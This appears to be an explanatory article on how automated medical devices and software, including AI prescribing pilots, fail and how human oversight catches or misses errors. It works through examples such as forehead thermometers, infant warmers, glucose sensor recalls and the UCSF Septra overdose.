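# Automation and human oversight in medical decisions: how small errors become life-threatening

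## What are automated decisions and human oversight in medicine?

An automated decision in medicine is a step in a patient's care that a machine carries out or strongly influences. The machine can be as simple as a thermometer or as complex as a program that renews prescriptions. Human oversight means that people watch such machines and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a job that an organisation deliberately gives to particular people, who monitor the system and intervene. By its account, oversight works only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. It is also useful when a doctor happens to notice a strange number, but a hospital can't rely on that happening.

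### From measurement to action

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) describes a 68-year-old in intensive care with type 2 diabetes and pneumonia. The pneumonia has led to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The patient needs insulin through a vein, at a rate that depends on their blood sugar. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, and too little lets it rise.

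On an ordinary ward, a sensor measures a patient's blood sugar and the electronic record stores the value. A rule or statistical model interprets it, for instance as "above target, raise the rate". A clinician decides whether to follow that recommendation, and a nurse sets the insulin pump. Someone may later notice that the patient is not responding as expected from the numbers.

An error can enter at any of these points. A glucose sensor under the skin can read falsely low when the patient lies on it. The record can attach a value to the wrong patient or lose its unit, and the number for the same blood sugar is about 18 times larger in milligrams per decilitre than in millimoles per litre. A rule that suits most patients can fail a particular one. Sujan and colleagues describe a septic patient who needs tighter glucose control than usual, which the software does not recognise. The clinician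 can misjudge, and even after a correct decision, a blocked tube can keep the insulin from reaching the patient.

Each step is also a chance to catch an earlier error, provided that the person there has another source of information. A nurse who sees a sweating, shaky patient beside a screen showing a normal glucose value has evidence that did not come from the sensor. This is an independent check, as is a laboratory measurement of a fresh blood sample. Repeating the measurement with the same faulty sensor looks like confirmation but is not an independent check. In a shared-cause failure, which safety engineers usually call a common-cause failure, a safeguard fails together with the thing it guards because both rely on the same faulty part.

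Once treatment has begun, people can only limit the damage, and how much they can limit it varies. A nurse can turn down an infusion within seconds of noticing a problem, but can't remove a drug that has already been injected.

### The size of an error and the size of its consequence

A machine's output can be only slightly wrong and still make a large difference to the patient, partly because so much of medicine relies on thresholds. If the cut-off for fever is 38.0 °C, a thermometer that reads half a degree low does no harm when it shows 37.0 °C as 36.5 °C, but it misses a fever when it shows 38.3 °C as 37.8 °C. A far bigger error may be safer because it is easier to notice, as when a thermometer shows 12 °C for a patient who is talking.

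The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, has begun to think about AI in similar terms. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly not policy, but it contains a useful grid with two axes, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first axis is what the software does: it gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares this with the standard practice of rating a device hazard's probability and severity separately, since a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there are fewer people between the software and the patient.

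*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the device consultancy Innolitics, relays the FDA's own examples of where software falls on the grid. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding a line that tells the user to talk to a doctor does not make the advice less directive. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists several gaps in the grid, including that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each region.

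### The systems in use in late 2026

The simplest machines only measure. A glucose sensor turns a chemical signal into a number and attaches no advice to it.

A closed loop connects a sensor like that to a device that treats the patient. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm predicts glucose levels from the sensor's readings and adjusts a pump's background flow of insulin, often while the wearer is asleep. Gaube and colleagues call these loops hybrid because the wearer still has to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal and start the mealtime dose. The FDA cleared one such algorithm, SmartAdjust, for type 2 diabetes after a study in which blood sugar control improved and the technology caused no serious adverse events.

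Ordering and dosing software handles prescriptions and calculates doses. A recent example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software uses the clinician's settings to compute the next instruction.

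Decision support tools give a clinician a warning or an estimate and leave the clinician to decide what to do. Examples include alarms that predict low blood sugar and scores for the risk of heart disease. Software that reads medical images is usually decision support too. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that examines a CT scan of the head, highlights regions that might be bleeding and attaches a probability, after which a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the scan.

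AI language models, which produce text, have spread fastest in medical paperwork. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes the "ambient scribe", which turns the conversation during a visit into a draft medical note. Many physicians say it reduces burnout, but insurers and regulators worry that it inflates bills by recording more diagnoses.

Very few systems make clinical decisions with no clinician involved, and the best known does not yet fully do so. In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law do not allow AI to do this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signalled that it would not step in. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that in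 phase one a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and in phase two the review takes place shortly afterwards. Straight Arrow News described the pilot as renewal without human oversight, which fits its eventual aim better than its first phase. The pilot was still in phase one when the state published its five-month results.

The FDA's public list of AI medical devices held 1,614 devices after an update on 4 September 2026. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's running log of device news, records the update, and both IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) give the total. Mesko counts 1,230 of the devices in radiology and 154 in cardiology.

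The figure of 1,614 is best read as a minimum. On the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications. Mesko writes that no authorised device uses a language model, but UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, seems to be a counterexample. The law firm Steptoe explains that in UpDoc a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's public summary of UpDoc mentions neither AI nor language models, which probably explains how a count could miss it. Much hospital software also falls outside the FDA's remit for devices.

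Authorisation also doesn't necessarily mean that a device has been shown to help patients. Mesko counts 1,553 of the devices as authorised through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without new clinical trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials. Three had evaluations of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may well work, but for nearly all of them nobody has measured whether patients end up better off.

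### Approving, supervising and auditing

People use "human in the loop" loosely, but here it means that a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. In phase one of the Doctronic pilot, for example, the physician is the reviewer. Requiring approval can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but a clinician has to check every output.

When a person supervises automation, the machine is already acting. Someone wearing an automated insulin pump does not approve each adjustment but can suspend the automation at any time. Sujan and colleagues describe a harder case, a hypothetical infusion pump that learns an intensive-care patient's insulin needs and changes the rate by itself. The pump might calculate a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale, switch to that scale, and display a marker of its uncertainty. A nurse who disagrees would then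 have to respond to a change that has already begun. The designers also have to decide when the pump should hand back control, to whom, and with what information. An early alert gives the nurse time to prepare before the pump loses control of the patient's blood sugar and the situation becomes an emergency.

Auditing reviews results afterwards, too late to help the patient in question, but it can uncover patterns that no single case reveals, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the patient population changes. Gaube and colleagues describe how a radiologist can correct one report, a safety officer can then notice the same fault recurring, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for that type of scan.

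Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion, moves in stages from physician approval to auditing. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each of the first 250 renewal requests before the prescription goes out, and the software's decisions must match the physicians' in more than 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the match must be above 99%. After that, they review a random sample every month. The software may differ from the physicians at most four times in the first stage and nine times in the second.

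These hurdles are a sensible test for common errors but a much weaker one for rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 2,000, physicians would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one such mistake in the first 250 renewals and about a 46% chance in all 1,250, assuming they recognised every mistake.

### What an effective reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the relevant evidence, enough time, the right skill and the authority to say no. The reviewer also needs a workable way to intervene, which is easy to forget. Gaube and colleagues give a more detailed list, but most of their conditions fall under these five.

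Evidence may be the hardest to supply. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software in the Doctronic pilot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. However, they were judging from what the software had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. If the software never asked about the rash, the reviewer cannot catch the omission by reading its summary. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from hospital discharge. An algorithm finds a patient fit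 to go home for physical therapy, but its data do not show that the patient, who cannot walk even on level ground, lives up several flights of stairs.

Saadeh and colleagues argue that if no reviewer could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame, the software has in effect made the decision, whatever the vendor calls it. They call this decision substitution and expect the pressure of a busy clinic to encourage it.

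Supervising an automated medical device requires both medical skill and knowledge of the machine. A nurse who supervises an autonomous pump has to know how to load the syringe and how to recognize when the pump has entered a situation its designers never planned for.

Authority to override AI outputs includes both formal permission and the practical freedom to use it. A hospital that rewards fast acceptance of those outputs reduces that freedom. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A legal duty to provide oversight does not guarantee that the oversight works.

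A reviewer who has all of this can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking when the machine flags nothing. For example, a doctor may order an incorrect dose that the software proposed, or a radiologist may miss a bleed because the software highlighted nothing. Heavy workloads and a long run of correct outputs both increase the bias, and experts are also susceptible.

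## How can a slightly wrong temperature reading endanger a patient?

Even an attentive reviewer is unlikely to notice that a thermometer reads 0.3 °C low, because the number is plausible, the device shows no error message, and many sick people have no fever. The harm depends on how the reading is used. A nurse or a computer may compare it with a cut-off and misclassify the patient, or a machine may use it to control a heater and bring a baby to the wrong temperature.

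### Forehead thermometers and missed fevers

Many hospitals take temperatures with an infrared scanner that a nurse slides across the forehead over the temporal artery. The method is quick and works on patients who can't hold a thermometer in their mouth. In 2022 Sivasubramanium Bhavani, a physician at Emory University, and his colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA comparing it with oral thermometers. ACP Hospitalist's *Forehead thermometers may be less accurate than oral thermometers in Black patients* (2022) reports the figures. The researchers searched the records of four hospitals and found 4,375 adults, 2,031 Black and 2,344 White, who had a suspected infection and whose temperature staff had taken both ways within an hour during the first day. They excluded readings that followed a dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which lowers fevers, and counted 38.0 °C or more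 as a fever.

In the White patients, the average forehead and oral readings differed by only 0.02 °C. In the Black patients, the forehead readings averaged 36.98 °C and the oral readings 37.05 °C. That 0.07 °C gap is too small for most clinical thermometers to display, yet the forehead scanner found a fever in 10.1% of the Black patients and the oral thermometer in 13.2%, a net difference of about 63 people. The difference was larger among patients whom staff measured both ways within an hour of arrival, when they decide how urgently each patient needs care. Of the 265 Black patients in this group, 23.4% had a fever by forehead and 35.8% by mouth. Of the 281 White patients, 27.8% had a fever by forehead and 26.0% by mouth.

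An average gap of 0.07 °C is probably too small to do this by itself. If the readings followed a bell curve and every forehead reading were 0.07 °C low, the share with a fever would fall from 13.2% to roughly 11.5%, not to 10.1%. The gap is probably wider in people who have a fever, which the average doesn't show because most of the patients didn't have one.

Stelfox, Straus and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Artery versus Bladder Thermometry during Adult Medical-Surgical Intensive Care Monitoring*, found that pattern in intensive care. They compared a forehead scanner with a thermometer inside a urinary catheter, which follows the temperature deep in the body much more closely than a mouth thermometer can. They collected 736 pairs of readings from 14 patients, with the two readings in each pair taken within a minute of each other. Only 7% of the forehead readings reached 38.3 °C, the study's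 definition of fever, compared with 23% of the bladder readings. On average, the forehead reading was 0.35 °C lower than the bladder reading when the bladder temperature was normal and 0.90 °C lower during a fever. It averaged 0.66 °C higher when the patient was too cold, so the scanner made both fevers and low temperatures look closer to normal.

The scanner missed 74% of the fever readings, but when it showed a fever, it was right nearly nine times in ten. I would not apply the 74% figure to an ordinary ward.

 

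Fourteen patients are few, and the researchers had picked people whose temperature had already swung by at least 1 °C.

The way a fever starts may explain part of the error in forehead readings. When an infection resets the body's thermostat upwards, the patient shivers and the skin can turn cold while the core heats up. *Tympanic temperature versus temporal temperature in patients with pyrexia and chills* (Yang, Kuo and colleagues, 2016) compared ear and forehead temperatures in 710 emergency patients in Taiwan. When the ear reading was between 38.0 and 39.0 °C, the forehead reading was 0.4 °C lower in patients without chills and 0.9 °C lower in patients with them. So the forehead scanner lags most while the temperature is climbing quickly, when an early sign of infection would be most useful.

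Children may be even harder to measure. *Inaccuracy of Temporal Thermometer Measurement by Age and Race* (2025), summarised by Dunbar, compared 1,526 pairs of forehead and oral or rectal readings from young emergency patients. In 26% of the pairs, one method showed a fever or an abnormally low temperature and the other did not. The odds of a missed fever were two to three times as high in children aged 12 and under as in older patients. Black patients had 27% higher odds of getting only a forehead reading, without a second measurement that could have exposed a mistake. However, the paired readings were taken up to 30 minutes apart, and some children took a fever medicine in between, so some of the disagreements must be real changes in temperature. Lee et al. (2025) found that infrared thermometers detect fever better in children than in other age groups, so the evidence on age is mixed.

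Bhavani's study doesn't show which thermometer was wrong, because neither one measured core temperature. In *Critical Error in Bhavani Paper Puts Black Patients at Risk*, Exergen blames the oral thermometers. Exergen has an interest in that conclusion because it makes a forehead scanner that, by its own count, more than half of US hospitals use. Its claim that oral thermometers miss fevers in Black patients is also hard to reconcile with Bhavani's figures, in which oral thermometers detected more fevers than the scanner did.

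A better reason for caution is that people with darker skin may run slightly warmer. In *Skin melanin is associated with body temperature regulation in humans and mice*, Bongers, Tovar and colleagues (2025) measured skin colour and oral temperature in 275 hospital patients and found a weak correlation of 0.17. Pigmented mice were also about 0.2 °C warmer than otherwise genetically matched albino mice. If the same holds for people, some of the extra oral "fevers" in Bhavani's study may reflect a higher normal temperature. In *Race and Temporal Temperature Measurement in Intraamniotic Infection*, Phillis, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found no difference in peak forehead temperature between Black and White patients with an infection of the womb, but they had no second thermometer to check the scanner against.

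### What a small bias does near a cut-off

An example with invented numbers shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose a patient's true temperature is 38.2 °C and the ward treats 38.0 °C or more as a fever. The thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 0.3 °C of their average.

If the thermometer is right on average, its readings centre on 38.2 °C, and it misses the fever when a reading is more than 0.2 °C too low. That is two thirds of a standard deviation, so on a bell curve it happens about 25% of the time. If the thermometer instead reads 0.3 °C low on average, its readings centre on 37.9 °C, which is below the cut-off, and it misses the fever about 63% of the time.

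For any true temperature T, and a thermometer that reads b degrees low on average, the chance of a miss is Φ((38.0 − T + b) / 0.3). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these results:

| True temperature | Chance of a miss, unbiased thermometer | Chance of a miss, thermometer reading 0.3 °C low |
|---|---|---|
| 38.1 °C | 37% | 75% |
| 38.2 °C | 25% | 63% |
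| 38.5 °C | 5% | 25% |
| 39.0 °C | under 0.1% | 1% |

The bias matters a great deal for patients with a mild fever, and doctors also have the least reason to doubt these patients' readings. It hardly matters for a patient at 39.0 °C.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias. If the nurse averages four readings, the random error halves to 0.15 °C. The chance of a miss then drops from 25% to 9% with the unbiased thermometer, but rises from 63% to 75% with the biased one because its average tends to be closer to 37.9 °C than a single reading is.

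A hospital that knew about the bias could lower its cut-off to 37.7 °C, which would bring the misses back to 25%. But this works only if the bias is the same for every patient. Yang and colleagues propose adding 0.4 °C for a patient without chills and 0.9 °C for one with them, so a single lower cut-off would either still miss some patients with chills or flag some people who have no fever.

### From a missed fever to late antibiotics

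The cut-off is often part of a score. Hospitals in the UK use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. On the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a temperature from 36.1 to 38.0 °C scores no points, 38.1 to 39.0 °C scores one, and anything higher scores two.

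One point can be enough to change the treatment. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, bases the deadline for antibiotics on the total score. Under its guideline *Suspected sepsis*, a patient with a suspected infection should get them within one hour if the score is 7 or more, within three hours if it is 5 or 6, and within six hours if it is 1 to 4.

Another invented patient is alert and breathing ordinary air. A breathing rate of 22 a minute scores two points, an oxygen saturation of 95% scores one, a systolic blood pressure of 105 scores one, and a pulse of 115 scores two. The patient's true temperature of 38.2 °C adds one more, for a total of 7 and a one-hour deadline. If the thermometer shows 37.9 °C instead, the total is 6 and the deadline is three hours. The nurse also recalculates the score every hour instead of every 30 minutes, so a corrected reading is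 likely to come later.

NICE builds in some protection against this. A clinician who is worried for another reason can raise the patient's risk level, whatever the score. Patients who score 5 or 6 also have a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. A result above 2 mmol/L moves them to the high-risk group. The lactate test is an independent check, but the clinician has up to an hour to review the result.

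Software can make a missed fever harder to notice. In a statement from Emory University, Bhavani pointed out that health systems use fever cut-offs to trigger sepsis alerts, and that an undetected fever won't trigger one. A busy doctor may then be reassured by the lack of an alert. The opposite error, such as a language model adding "fever" to a summary, could wrongly put a patient over the same cut-off.

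The harm from the delay seems to depend on how ill the patient is. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) reports a study of 71,593 patients with suspected infection at nine hospitals, by Chanu Rhee of the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute and colleagues. They used a version of the score that also included laboratory results. Among patients who scored 7 or more, each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in hospital deaths. For patients in shock, whose circulation is failing, the rise was 1.5 points an hour. The researchers found no link between delay and death in patients who scored below 7.

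If delay caused all of that rise, two extra hours would cause about one more death for every 100 patients whom a low reading had moved from the one-hour group to the three-hour group. This estimate is probably too high for the patient in the example, who only just reaches 7, because the high-risk group's average includes much sicker people. Doctors also don't always wait until the deadline.

A smaller study linked later antibiotics to a higher death rate regardless of severity. According to ContagionLive's *“Golden Hour” to Start Antibiotic in Suspected Sepsis*, Philippon and colleagues studied 872 adults with suspected sepsis. Of those who got antibiotics within an hour, 9.6% died in hospital within 28 days, compared with 14.7% of those who got them later. The researchers consider even the three-hour allowance potentially harmful. Neither study assigned the timing at random, so doctors may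 have been slower to treat patients who were harder to diagnose and more likely to die anyway. Rhee's study is much larger, which makes its finding for less ill patients more convincing.

### Do patients come to harm?

An experienced doctor who sees a confused patient breathing fast will not withhold antibiotics because a thermometer shows 37.9 °C. Fever is an unreliable sign of sepsis. *Exploring temperature trajectories* (2025) sorted emergency patients with sepsis by how their temperature changed over time, and about 74% had a normal pattern. Clinicians therefore already have to recognise sepsis without a fever. Bhavani's study also measured how often thermometers detected fevers, not how many patients were treated late or died.

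*Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (Straus, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) offers the best support for this objection. It covers 385 children with sepsis at one American hospital. The median time to antibiotics was 84 minutes for children with a fever and 95.5 minutes for those between 36.1 and 37.9 °C, a difference that chance could easily explain. A high score on the hospital's sepsis screen and existing illnesses were associated with faster treatment, but temperature on its own was not.

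Still, the study's design would hide much of the harm that a missed fever could do. The study measured time from when a child met enough warning criteria to set off the hospital's alert, so it did not count any delay that a low reading caused before then. It also included only children who had received antibiotics and fluids within six hours of arrival, which excluded those whose sepsis the staff overlooked for longer and those they sent home.

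The evidence in adults suggests the opposite. Straus and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adults with sepsis and a normal temperature got slower treatment and died more often. They suggest that fever raises less suspicion in children than in adults because it is so common among children in emergency departments. *Comparing the Prognostic Impacts of Delayed Administration of Appropriate Antimicrobials* found that, among older patients with bacteria in the blood, delaying the right antibiotic did more harm to those without a fever.

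These comparisons can't show how a faulty thermometer affects patients, because most of the patients without a fever on the chart really didn't have one. Failure to develop a fever can itself be a sign of a weak immune response. Straus and colleagues recorded deaths in 5.0% of the children with a normal temperature and 1.1% of those with a fever, even though both groups got antibiotics at about the same speed, so something other than delay must explain at least part of the difference. The size of that difference is also uncertain, because there were only four deaths in one group and three in the other. REBEL EM's *Another Piece of Equipment with Racial Bias*, a critique of Bhavani's study written for emergency doctors, also describes the effect on patients as unclear.

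The closest outcome data come from a different device, the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood and can read too high. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in blood samples from patients in hospital with COVID-19, and identified patients whose falsely high readings had hidden their need for treatment. Those patients got treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose need staff had recognised, and their odds of returning to hospital were 2.4 times as high.

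A delay of under an hour seems too short to explain so many readmissions. The false readings may also have led doctors to send people home too early, or the misread patients may have differed in other ways. Even so, this is much better evidence than a comparison of patients with and without fevers, because it follows people whom a device misread. A similar study of thermometers would need to record every patient's core temperature and what happened to them afterwards.

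### When the reading controls a heater

Newborns, especially premature ones, can struggle to stay warm, so hospitals often place them on an open bed under an infrared heater called a radiant warmer. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Infant Warmer System* (2017), which concerns overheating power cords, also explains how these warmers work. In manual mode, a clinician sets the heater's power. In servo mode, the clinician sets a temperature, a probe on the baby's skin measures its temperature, and a controller adjusts the heater to bring the measurement to the chosen value.

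Servo mode is a closed loop, so an error in the measurement becomes an error in the baby's temperature. Suppose the set value is S, the temperature inside the baby's body is T, and the probe reads b degrees below T. The controller receives only the probe's reading, T − b, and keeps adding heat while this reading is below S. The heating levels off when T − b = S, when the baby's temperature is S + b.

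For example, suppose the set temperature is 36.5 °C and the probe reads 1 °C below the baby's actual temperature. When the baby is at 36.5 °C, the probe reads 35.5 °C, so the controller turns up the heater. The baby warms to 37.5 °C before the display shows 36.5 °C, even though the controller is working correctly. If the probe read 1 °C too high, the same process would leave the baby at 35.5 °C.

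If an infant warmer's sensor reads too low, the heater keeps warming the baby until the reading matches the temperature the staff set. The baby is then too hot, but the display looks normal. An ordinary thermometer would keep showing the low reading, which someone might eventually question.

GE Healthcare's *Panda iRes and Giraffe Warmer Baby Temperature Addendum Rev A* (2017), a safety notice for two of its warmers, reports that some customers found a baby's temperature in the armpit, rectum or ear to be up to 2.4 °C higher than the reading from the skin of the abdomen. With the warmer set to 36.5 °C, the baby's temperature could be as high as 38.9 °C. A doctor could easily mistake this for a fever and start looking for an infection.

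A faulty probe may account for only part of the 2.4 °C. Skin is normally a little cooler than the inside of the body, and GE Healthcare gives 0.5 °C as a typical difference. Poor contact between the probe and the skin can add to this difference. The controller responds to both in the same way because it regulates only the temperature at the probe.

No alarm sounded in these cases because an infant warmer's temperature alarm goes off when the measured temperature strays too far from the set value, and here the two matched. The alarm and the heater relied on the same probe, so one bad reading made both fail (a shared-cause failure). The alarm is still useful when the heater breaks, because the probe registers the baby's cooling. It may also catch a probe that suddenly falls off, if the reading drops faster than the heater can compensate. It can't detect a constant difference between the probe's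 reading and the baby's temperature. A second alarm on the same probe would also miss this difference, as would a nurse who looked at the display every ten minutes.

GE Healthcare therefore told staff to take the baby's temperature with a separate thermometer, in the armpit, rectum or ear, at least every two hours. This thermometer doesn't have to be especially accurate, because an error of 0.3 °C, though enough to hide a mild fever, is too small to hide a gap of 2.4 °C. GE Healthcare also told staff to watch for red skin, sweating and a fast heartbeat, none of which depends on the probe. These checks limit how long a baby spends overheated, though nearly two hours could still pass between measurements.

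If the gap exceeds 0.5 °C, the notice recommends checking the probe's contact, moving the probe, changing the set value or switching to manual mode. Changing the set value is quick, but it works only while the gap stays the same. Suppose the gap is 1.5 °C and a nurse lowers the set value to 35.5 °C, and the baby settles at 37.0 °C. If a colleague later presses the probe back into place and the gap shrinks to 0.5 °C, the baby will cool to 36.0 °C, again without a temperature alarm.

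GE Healthcare had published an alert headed "Elevated Patient Temperature" for the same warmers eight years earlier, in *Panda iRes and Giraffe Warmers Field Safety Notice Jan 2009* (2009). The 2017 notice gives the largest gap that customers reported, but not the number of babies affected or any injuries, so it is good evidence that the failure happens but gives little indication of how often.

### Glucose sensors that read low

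People with diabetes face a similar problem when a glucose sensor reads too low. In late 2025, Abbott warned customers about some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) reports that about 3 million sensors were affected. The FDA's first alert relayed Abbott's count of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November 2025. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* raised the injury count to 860 as of 7 January 2026, while the number of deaths remained seven. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* reports that the FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

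This harm was reported as associated with the fault, which doesn't prove that the fault caused it. About 60 of the injuries in the first count occurred in the United States, but none of the deaths did, according to Abbott's statement in NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* (2025). The later total amounts to roughly one reported serious injury per 3,500 affected sensors. The true rate could be higher, because people don't report every injury, or lower, because people with diabetes can become seriously ill for other reasons while wearing a sensor.

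The FDA warned that users who trust a falsely low reading may eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay their insulin, all of which raise their real blood sugar. Like the warmer's controller, the user is responding to a wrong reading. If the sensor reads 3 mmol/L low and the user keeps the display at 6, their blood sugar is really 9. One unnecessary snack does little damage, which is why the FDA stressed false readings over an extended period. In someone who depends on injected insulin, taking too little for long can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

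But the wearer of a glucose sensor, unlike a warmer's controller, has evidence besides the sensor's reading. Unusual thirst and frequent urination suggest high blood sugar, whatever the display shows. A finger-prick test measures a drop of blood with a separate device, so it provides an independent check, like the second thermometer beside the warmer. It is hard to know when to do one, because a steady, reassuring reading of 6 gives the wearer no reason to test.

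An automated insulin pump can make the same error without any human decision. If its sensor reads low, the pump cuts back the background insulin until the displayed blood sugar returns to the target, which leaves the real level above it. An alarm for high blood sugar that uses the same sensor will sound late or not at all. The wearer may be asleep, and if a false alarm for low blood sugar wakes them, they will probably eat something sugary, which raises their blood sugar further.

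The FDA's warning about the Libre 3 sensors concerns decisions people make, so the injury counts don't measure how often pumps go wrong in this way. A sensor that reads too high would be more dangerous with a pump, because the pump would add insulin that it cannot remove, and blood sugar can fall to a dangerous level within hours.

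## How does a wrong dose get past several people and machines?

In most hospitals, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all handle a drug order before the patient gets the drug, and software checks it along the way. A wrong dose can still get through because some checks only compare the drug with the order, so they miss errors in the order itself. People also tend to treat earlier approvals as evidence that a strange dose is correct.

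### An overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but that evening a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and wrote a book prompted by the case. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he describes what each safeguard did.

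The error began with an attempt to correct the order. According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist asked the doctor to change her first entry to 160 mg, which is one tablet. The ordering software kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, and her first entry had been in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. She typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram. The boy weighed about 38½ kg, so the order came to about 38½ tablets. Wachter told Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015) that the screen should have made the unit as obvious as a caps lock light.

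The software also checked the size of the dose and correctly warned the doctor of an overdose, but she closed the warning. *Alert Fatigue*, an article on the US government's patient safety website PSNet, reports that colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts. The pharmacist also got a warning and closed it. Wachter writes in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's pharmacists were getting 160,000 warnings a month.

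The pharmacist could also have noticed the wrong unit without an alert. But the pharmacist was sharing a room the size of a camper van with three others, and probably expected the new order to be right, having asked for it.

The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed the number of tablets ordered and could not judge whether that number made sense. Wachter thinks a technician pouring tablets from a jar, as technicians did in earlier years, would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on.

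The nurse thought the dose was strange. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months and considered asking the head nurse. But the head nurse was busy, and the nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward and didn't want to look foolish. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study. She asked him about the tablets, but he didn't know, and his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Since a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, she relied on the barcode scanner to check the dose.

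The scanner compared the tablets with the order. When the nurse scanned the first tablet, it showed that 38 more were due. In Wachter's phrase, the barcode's job at that stage is to "defend the order". It protects the patient from a nurse who picks up the wrong drug, but here the nurse had the right drug and the order was wrong. She mistook the match for a second opinion on the dose. Comparing the order with the boy's usual dose, which the staff had on record, would have provided an independent check.

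Some hours later he complained of anxiety and tingling and felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. UCSF didn't fire anyone.

### How a small slip becomes a huge dose

A thermometer that reads half a degree low matters mostly when the patient's temperature is near a cut-off. A mistake in units is worse because it multiplies the dose, and the number on the screen can still be the one the doctor meant to type.

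| Slip | Dose multiplied by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 2.2 | A 20 kg child weighs 44 lb and gets the dose for someone of 44 kg |
| Total for the day given at every dose | The number of doses a day | Three times the intended amount of a drug taken three times a day |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 10 | 0.625 mg instead of 0.0625 mg |
| Milligrams instead of micrograms | 1,000 | 50 mg instead of 50 micrograms |
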